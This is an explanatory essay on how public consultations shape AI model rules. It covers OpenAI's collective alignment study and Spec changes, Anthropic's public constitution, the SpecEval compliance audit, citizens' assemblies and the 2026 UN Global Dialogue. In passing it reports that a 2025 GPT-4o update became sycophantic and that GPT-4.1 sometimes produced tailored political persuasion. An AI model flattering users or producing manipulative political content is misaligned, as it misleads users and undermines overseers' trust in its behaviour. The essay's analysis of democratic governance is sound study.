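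However, staff chose what the participants would look at. They built the prompts around twelve parts of the Spec that OpenAI considered subjective, including fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants therefore had little opportunity to object to anything else in the document. Three of the four responses to each prompt reflected different opinions about the ideal answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

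The participants had ranked responses, but the Spec consists of rules, so OpenAI needed a way to compare the two. It built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that uses the Spec to rank the same four responses. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, OpenAI found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

Four responses form six pairs. A person who orders five of those pairs the same way as the ranker agrees with it on 83% of pairs. A random ranking would agree on 50%, on average.

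It is hard to know how much of the 80% agreement is due to the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preference data, which it acknowledges probably influences how the ranker interprets the rules. The ranker's choices might match people's quite often even without the Spec, and running it that way would give a useful baseline. Many of the rules are also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could turn into different rankings.

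Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI compared participants' views with its own. It looked mainly for preferences that participants shared, and left their disagreements with one another for later research. A question that splits people six to four, like the choice between the two replies to the grieving user, would therefore not have led to a proposal.

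### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements between people and the ranker into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that increased the ranker's agreement with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

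The automated version could handle far more data but missed some subtleties. In one conversation, the researcher could infer that people would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated version did not notice this. It also relied on the ranker both to find disagreements and to test solutions, so a mistake in how the ranker interpreted the Spec could lead to an unnecessary amendment.

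Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the study could not measure. They were also less willing to change the Spec's higher-authority rules, which users and developers cannot override.

Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and accepts that its interpretation may not match what people meant. For example, someone who ranked a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory first may have liked its bluntness or just found it clearer than the other three. The written explanations help, but asking people whether the proposed rules were what they wanted would have been a more direct test.

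### What OpenAI adopted and what it set aside

Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it set aside.

The adopted change concerned political content. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. A user can therefore ask for a speech in favour of a candidate, though the old wording arguably allowed that too. OpenAI distinguishes such clarifications from changes of principle in its summary of the study.

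Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to offer this, but needed more research and product work to do so responsibly.

These concerns are reasonable because participants judged one reply at a time. A letter that appeals to one undecided voter looks harmless on its own, and nothing in the task would have prompted participants to consider a campaign sending ten million of them. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which participants did not have to weigh against children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

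But the company could have told the participants about those concerns and asked whether they still wanted the change. Some would probably have changed their minds. Instead, staff overruled the participants for reasons they had no chance to discuss during the study.

### What had happened by late 2026

The changes entered the Model Spec. OpenAI updated it on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after announcing the study, and its *Model Release Notes* credit the Collective Alignment process with several improvements. The new political wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

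That version still bars tailored political persuasion, even when people want it for themselves. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. In the recommended reply, the model gives general arguments for the other candidate but declines to tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

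In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adult users, and chief executive Sam Altman defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The Spec published later that month still restricted erotica to special contexts, such as medical or historical ones. Almost a year later the company had repeatedly postponed the feature and had no launch date, according to the Brazilian news article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). Even if the feature does launch, the study will deserve only limited credit, because OpenAI already favoured the idea.

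OpenAI also revised the Spec in October and December 2025 and in August 2026, mainly to add guidance on mental health, teenagers and false premises. In its release notes, OpenAI does not attribute any of these revisions to another round of collective alignment. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes collective alignment as one of the ways OpenAI gathers feedback. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

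Anthropic's exercise changed its products less. The model it trained on the public's constitution was a research model. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. When it replaced its lists of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Its announcement did not describe a public consultation like the one in 2023.

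### Consultations without a document to change

Other consultations have reached more countries but are harder to connect to any model. Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, regularly asking about 1,000 people around the world what they hope for and fear from AI. It publishes the answers and also works on AI model tests that draw on public concerns. Developers can use the results but don't have to compare them with their own rules or explain how they responded.

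Meta's community forums give participants more time to think. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed the issues in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most found it acceptable for a chatbot to remember past conversations or seem human-like, as long as users knew.

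Chatbots that remember their users are now common, but companies had commercial reasons to build this feature anyway, so its spread doesn't show that the forum had any influence. No public record seems to link a particular rule for Meta's models to the forums, or a particular change in any developer's specification to the Global Dialogues. Staff may well have read the results and acted on them, but outsiders can't check. With OpenAI's study, they can at least compare two versions of a sentence.

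### Do adopted principles change behaviour?

Putting a principle into a document helps users only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked this for 16 models from six developers. It set the modest standard that a company's model should follow the company's published rules, at least when the company's own model is the judge.

The researchers split each set of rules into separate statements and had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each, keeping 20 per statement. A model from the company that wrote the rules then answered the prompts and judged whether its own answers complied. Anthropic's answers complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often models comply in everyday use. Google's figure is also hard to interpret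 because it is based on 2022 rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and it isn't clear that Google meant its later Gemini models to follow them.

The AI judges' verdicts were sometimes misleading. OpenAI's Spec told models to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, and the judges marked this as a violation. The judges had applied the wording correctly, so the rule was at fault. A rule drafted from public input could easily have the same problem.

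A high score doesn't prove that the document caused the behaviour, either. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic presumably never trained them to follow it. Any well-behaved assistant will satisfy rules such as being honest or showing empathy. OpenAI's rule that refusals should be about one sentence long and not preach was more revealing. GPT models did well on it and most others did badly, which suggests that OpenAI trained for it specifically.

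This is a problem for public input, because the methods that select principles favour the ones almost everybody accepts, which a model is most likely to follow already. If the public's constitution and Anthropic's both include honesty, adding the public's version will make little difference. Principles that would visibly change a model are more likely to be distinctive or disputed, and a consensus threshold removes many of them.

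Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the audit, because its two models differed only in their constitutions. The change in bias and the increase in refusals suggest that principles from the public can alter a model's behaviour, though modestly. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They could now use Ahmed and colleagues' method, writing test prompts for each of the public's principles, and compare the two models.

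OpenAI says that its models do not fully match the Spec. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, as in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic despite a rule against it. And no training can cover every situation users will create. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own compliance tests, which Guo and Wolfe designed, and reported that newer models follow the Spec better than older ones. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by rules it wrote later.

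None of this shows whether the sentence OpenAI changed after its study affected anyone's conversation, and the SpecEval audit tested models from before the change. The audit found that GPT-4.1 was comparatively weak at avoiding political manipulation, so some users were presumably getting tailored political content that the Spec prohibited and that many study participants later said they wanted.

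A researcher could test the new wording by asking models from before and after the update to write the same persuasive speeches about different candidates and parties, then counting the refusals. Twenty requests per model would be too few, because a difference between 15 speeches written by the older model and 18 by the newer one could easily be chance.

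## Does public input give a developer a democratic mandate?

OpenAI collected the preferences of roughly 1,000 people in a 2025 study, and staff reworded part of the Model Spec as a result. This gave the participants some influence but no authority, because staff could, and did, turn down their other requests.

A democratic mandate is authority to decide, based on a public's consent and given through a process that the public can accept and hold to account. A survey finding that 60% of people prefer the secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" gives the developer information. If the developer then makes that reply the default, the respondents have influenced the decision, but they have authority over it only if the developer must follow the result even when it would rather not.

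Information about public opinion often has no influence. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. Each poll also used different wording, and Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals.

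In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore writes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. She complains that the company still gave its users no say in the constitution it published in January 2026.

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for how much power an authority has handed to a public process. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. At successively higher levels, the public process informs decisions, specifies the options, makes the decisions, starts new decision processes and, at the top, governs how the whole system works. The two developer cases roughly reached the level of informing decisions. The scale measures power separately from quality, so a badly run referendum can have far more power than an excellent advisory panel, which may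 have none.

### What a mandate requires

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a democratic process should include the people subject to its decisions, give them equal and effective chances to take part, let them learn enough to judge, and leave them in control of the agenda. A mandate also has to bind somebody. Together, these ideas suggest six tests:

- **An identified public.** Consent comes from someone in particular, such as the adult citizens of Brazil or everyone who uses a chatbot.
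- **Fair selection.** If only some members of that public take part, the others had a fair chance of being among them.
- **Control of the agenda.** Participants can raise questions that the organiser would rather avoid.
- **Informed judgement.** They have the time and evidence to work out what they are agreeing to.
- **Binding effect.** The developer has to carry out the decision.
- **Accountability afterwards.** The public can find out what happened to its decision, and can reverse it or replace the people in charge.

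The table applies these tests to typical versions of four methods. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery spend days or weeks learning about an issue, debating it and writing recommendations. Spada and Peixoto trace the idea to Dahl, who proposed a "minipopulus" of this kind in 1970.

| Test | Paid annotation | Representative survey | Online statement vote | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
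| Identified public | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Fair selection | No | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Control of the agenda | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Informed judgement | Only about the guidelines | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Binding effect | No | No | Only if promised | Only if promised |
| Accountability afterwards | No | No | Weak | Weak |

Paid annotation has the weakest claim to a democratic mandate, yet it probably shapes models more than the other three methods, because annotators' choices go straight into the training data. Anthropic's 2023 exercise used a matched sample, so its participants were better selected than those in a typical statement vote.

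Of the forms of public input, a citizens' assembly has the best claim to a democratic mandate, but leaders who promise to act on its results may break that promise. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 almost immediately. French voters could at least vote against him at the next election, whereas chatbot users can't vote out a developer's chief executive.

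### Why developers say they cannot wait

A chatbot has to give the grieving user some answer. If a developer waited for a global assembly before choosing a default, the model would default to whatever its training data happened to favour. Someone therefore has to decide now, and a developer that consults 1,000 people will probably decide better than one that consults nobody. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support, because the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Users who dislike the result can also change the settings or switch to a competitor.

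This is a good argument for acting and for asking people first, but it doesn't turn their answers into consent. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without permission, but has to ask once the patient wakes up. By the same reasoning, a developer that sets defaults out of necessity should treat them as provisional and say who could overturn them. The option of leaving is also weaker if all the major chatbots share the same slant, as the Meta study found for everyday questions. It doesn't help people who are affected by a chatbot without using one.

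### Participation without power

Critics worry that consultation makes a company's decisions look democratic while leaving the company in control. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports three objections by Claudia Chwalisz to the experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The labs set the agenda, so key questions are often excluded. The public's input doesn't bind the labs. And the processes fall short of normal democratic standards, for instance by using narrow samples or leaving out people who know little about AI.

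The complaint about the agenda is the hardest to fix from inside a company. Participants can rank replies about politics or grief, but they don't get to decide whether the company should train a more powerful model next year. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three AI constitutions but not write any, and the labs would supply some of the candidates. The council would have a real choice, but its members could do little if none of the candidate constitutions contained what they wanted.

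The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* extends the criticism to research, where AI labs have funded work on random selection and deliberation. It argues for more attention to lasting democratic publics. Unlike an assembly that disbands after a few weekends, a trade union or a patients' association can still be there if a company later breaks its promise.

Austin (2026) makes the related point in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected the executives who decide how much risk the public should bear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint safety body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But Austin argues that FINRA works because a government agency supervises it, and the AI companies' version has no such supervisor.

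Advisory input can still change policy. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a British project in which teachers ran classroom discussions about generative AI with more than 1,000 students over six weeks. The project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The students couldn't force the government to act on their views, but they were advising a department that could set rules for everyone and answered to an elected parliament.

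### An assembly outside the companies

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a global consultation in three stages. First, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would draft a statement from the answers within months. Second, people would debate the draft with one another online. Third, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the earlier text.

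She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users don't represent humanity and the labs control the models that would summarise their answers. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. That is partly fair, but the correction took a very long time and the people left out had to fight for it, so an interim AI constitution would need a fixed date for its replacement.

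A month later, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed how fast companies should develop AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argued for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments. They compared the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player fears being the only one to cooperate.

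Suppose a lab gets 4 points if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever the rival does. Slowing down is the better choice only if the lab is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Each lab therefore needs assurance that the other will slow down, which according to Landemore and Tang requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the labs to apply the labs' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

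This explains why independence matters so much to them, and why an assembly might be useful even without an army or a court to enforce its decisions. But its usefulness depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slowed down were worth 5, each lab would do better to race even if it were sure the other would slow down. The labs could then ignore even a sensible limit announced by an assembly.

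### Local and continuing control

Tang's *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how Taiwan dealt with a flood of AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, and 447 people who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation deliberated online in groups of ten. A language model combined the proposals from the 44 virtual rooms. Tang says that 85% of the participants agreed with the package and the other 15% could live with it. Tang told the AI Now Institute in an interview that legal drafts followed in May and that everything had passed by July.

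The essay says the scam ads were gone by 2025, while elsewhere Tang says ads impersonating people fell by 94%. Either result would be impressive, but without a comparison it is hard to separate the assembly's effect from that of the laws, which experts might have drafted anyway. Only about one in 450 of the people who received a text took part, so the assembly may have over-represented people who cared about scams, even though it matched the population in other ways.

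This is the clearest case here of public deliberation leading to binding rules for technology companies. The assembly supplied the ideas and made them somewhat safer politically to support, but parliament made the rules binding when it voted unanimously for the laws.

Tang wants communities to have this kind of control all the time. Tang reports that assemblies in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced different model specifications, which is a reason to doubt that one national document would suit both cities. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose many small AI systems that a neighbourhood, school or faith group can own, inspect, correct and switch off. A bereavement group at a mosque and a secular hospice could run different chatbots, and each could later change how its own behaves.

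The approach does well on agenda control and accountability, unlike most public input, but it helps less with the large models that local systems are built on. Tang told the AI Now Institute that a country with its own servers but a model governed by the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing has not democratised anything. Tang and Green accept that local systems complement the alignment of frontier models but can't replace it. Letting a town decide how its chatbot talks about death, for example, doesn't protect the town from a model that helps someone in another country build a weapon.

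### Can a sample consent for everyone else?

A good sample shows what a population would probably say, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont denies that the sample can decide on the population's behalf. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that giving assemblies the power to make decisions would reduce the legitimacy of the political system as a whole.

Lafont argues that assembly members start out resembling everybody else, but then hear evidence and change their minds, as they are meant to. By the end, their views may no longer match those of the people they stand for. Someone outside the assembly who still disagrees has to obey a conclusion that nobody has persuaded her to accept, reached by people she didn't choose and can't remove. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont compares the idea that assembly members represent the people simply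 by resembling them with populists' claim to embody the people.

Defenders reply that we defer to others all the time, and can do so sensibly if we judge for ourselves whom to trust and how far. The abstract of The Living Library's *Empowered mini-publics* argues that mini-public members remain ordinary, accountable citizens connected to the wider public. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a commentary on the debate over Lafont's book of that name, cites André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg's point that people who didn't take part can still trust an assembly's recommendations.

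Trust is a reason to take a recommendation seriously, but it doesn't amount to authorisation. Ireland found a better solution when it changed its abortion law. An assembly of 99 citizens studied the issue and recommended liberalising the law in 2017, and the whole electorate then decided on the constitutional change in a 2018 vote. No developer has tried anything similar, although a company that can question 81,000 users in a week could also ask them to approve or reject an assembly's draft.

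The problem gets worse as the public grows. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which Davies offers as a model for AI, brought together 100 people for over 40 hours of learning before the COP30 climate summit. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, a country with 1% of that population, such as Germany, would have a 37% chance of having no member (0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.37). Organisers could reserve a seat for Germany, but they couldn't do so for every country, because there are far more than 100.

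### Which public counts for a global product?

A company could treat its users as the public, but that leaves out people who are affected because their teacher, employer or police force uses the model. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should always ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

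Counting everyone in the world equally is fairer in principle, but it would greatly change whose views carry weight. A third of the participants in OpenAI's study were American, about eight times Americans' share of the world's population. Counting each country equally would give Iceland the same weight as India.

There may be no single right public to consult, because a model's rules cover very different things. Davies recommends subsidiarity, the principle that affected communities should decide at the lowest possible level, within the limits of universal human rights. How a model comforts a grieving user mostly affects that user, so she should decide, though a community might set the default. A city could decide how a chatbot answers questions about city services. Help with biological weapons affects everyone, so no town or country has a good claim to permit it alone.

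Somebody still has to sort the questions into levels, and a developer that does this privately keeps the most important decision for itself. People will also disagree about the sorting. Some religious believers will say that a chatbot's advice about abortion concerns everyone, while other people will say it concerns only the woman who asked.

### When should a majority lose?

Suppose 60% of people vote that a chatbot should never discuss prayer, even with a believer who asks to. The majority would lose very little if the chatbot answered her, but she would lose a great deal if it refused. Majorities have a weak claim to control what other people hear in private, but a stronger one when a reply could harm someone outside the conversation.

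Democracies also protect some rights from majority votes, partly because a majority that silences its opponents makes the next vote meaningless. Developers could similarly write human rights into every model and let the public decide the rest, but governments disagree about how prominent those rights should be. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Leaving rights out of a short statement isn't the same as rejecting them, and many of these countries have ratified human rights treaties. Civil society groups wanted specific bans, including on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil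 society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

Safety is a harder case, because the developer often knows things the public doesn't and may have to act within hours. But OpenAI alone judged its reasons for refusing to allow tailored political persuasion. A constitutional court that overrules a majority at least applies a text somebody else adopted, and it doesn't sell the product in question.

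*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly is good at deciding which values matter and how much risk to accept, but bad at diagnosing a technical fault or running an emergency. It should therefore set the limits of emergency action in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. A developer could similarly publish its grounds for overriding the public before a consultation begins, and have an outside panel check afterwards whether each override met them.

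### Who speaks for a community?

Local control requires deciding who speaks for a community. A developer that wants to know how to comfort Catholics might ask a bishop, who can describe the Church's teaching but may be a poor guide to what a divorced Catholic wants to hear after her mother's funeral. Official representatives tend to be older, more orthodox and more interested in keeping the group together than the people they represent. The evidence on annotators supports this concern, since individuals within a country differed from each other far more than countries did.

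Tang and Green concede that a model's local scope doesn't prove that the community controls it. They want to know who can object, who has to answer, and what happens after a failure. Tang would have Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations tune models to their own cultures, which seems much better than having Taipei or California do it for them. But each nation would still need a way for its dissenters to be heard.

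Communities have a claim of their own, particularly over sacred knowledge or an endangered language, and outsiders who seek out dissenters can undermine it. A reasonable compromise would let a community's institutions set the default for its own system and let any member privately choose a different setting. That wouldn't work for decisions that can't vary by person, such as whether a model may reproduce a sacred text at all.

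### Principles that people could justify to each other

All the methods so far collect what people want and combine it. Some philosophers think that this is the wrong model from the start.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. He considered several possible sources, including human rights that different traditions already agree on and the principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, and that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

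This is a contractualist view, which holds that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. A librarian, for example, is expected to help anyone who asks, and towns don't poll residents on whether that includes helping Muslims find the Quran. A resident who dislikes Islam can see why he would want the same standard applied to him.

In the case of the grieving user, a believer could reasonably reject "never mention faith, even if asked", because it denies her comfort to spare others a mild annoyance. An atheist could reject "offer everyone a prayer". Neither has much reason to object to "ask what would help, then follow the answer". That principle also did well on group-aware consensus in the Polis example, but the two tests differ, because a rule that 95% of every group likes can still be unjustifiable to the 5% who bear its whole burden.

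The democratic theorist Mansbridge (2020), in *A Citizen-Centered Theory*, argues that as people depend on one another more, states will need more coercion and must take more seriously the need to justify it to those they coerce. The same demand for a reason applies to a chatbot's refusal, though a refusal is much milder than a prison sentence.

Under this method, somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable. If the developer's staff do it, they have more discretion than they would under a vote, and they may be inclined to find their own views reasonable. If the affected people judge and then disagree, they need a way to settle it, which probably means voting. The method avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping rankings, but somebody still has to choose. Several principles may also pass the test, since "offer both kinds of comfort briefly" seems about as defensible as "ask first".

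Contractualists can accept much of this. They can use surveys to find out how a rule would burden people, and votes to choose among principles that nobody has good reason to reject. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly set a minimum for each person, then maximise the average among the models that meet it. Combining justification and aggregation in this way seems more promising than using either alone. But it still wouldn't produce a mandate by itself, because everyone could accept a principle that nobody has authorised.

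### Assemblies and the United Nations in 2026

The most organised attempt to give assemblies a role in international AI governance centred on the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, Davies and other campaigners asked the UN to create a standing Citizens' Track that would support local assemblies around the world, feed their conclusions into the Dialogue, and report back on what governments did with them. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls the places where a formal process has to consider this evidence "docking points".

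The campaigners launched the Citizens' Track on AI on 7 July at a roundtable hosted by the Geneva Graduate Institute (Connected by Data, 2026). In September, the track held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A separate coalition is planning deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue, in more than 100 countries.

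None of this gave an assembly binding power over a government or a developer. CADE's list of the main themes in the co-chairs' summary includes access to AI, human rights, child protection and international cooperation, but not citizens' assemblies. The Dialogue had little power to share in any case. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a space for comparing and contesting approaches to regulation without replacing existing processes. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes "a glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose.

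The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and its discussions will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation at the end of that year. Even Landemore, who would like the UN to convene the final global assembly, doesn't expect the assembly's constitution for AI to bind anyone as a treaty would. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners cite it. She also notes that many countries that signed the declaration violate it every day.
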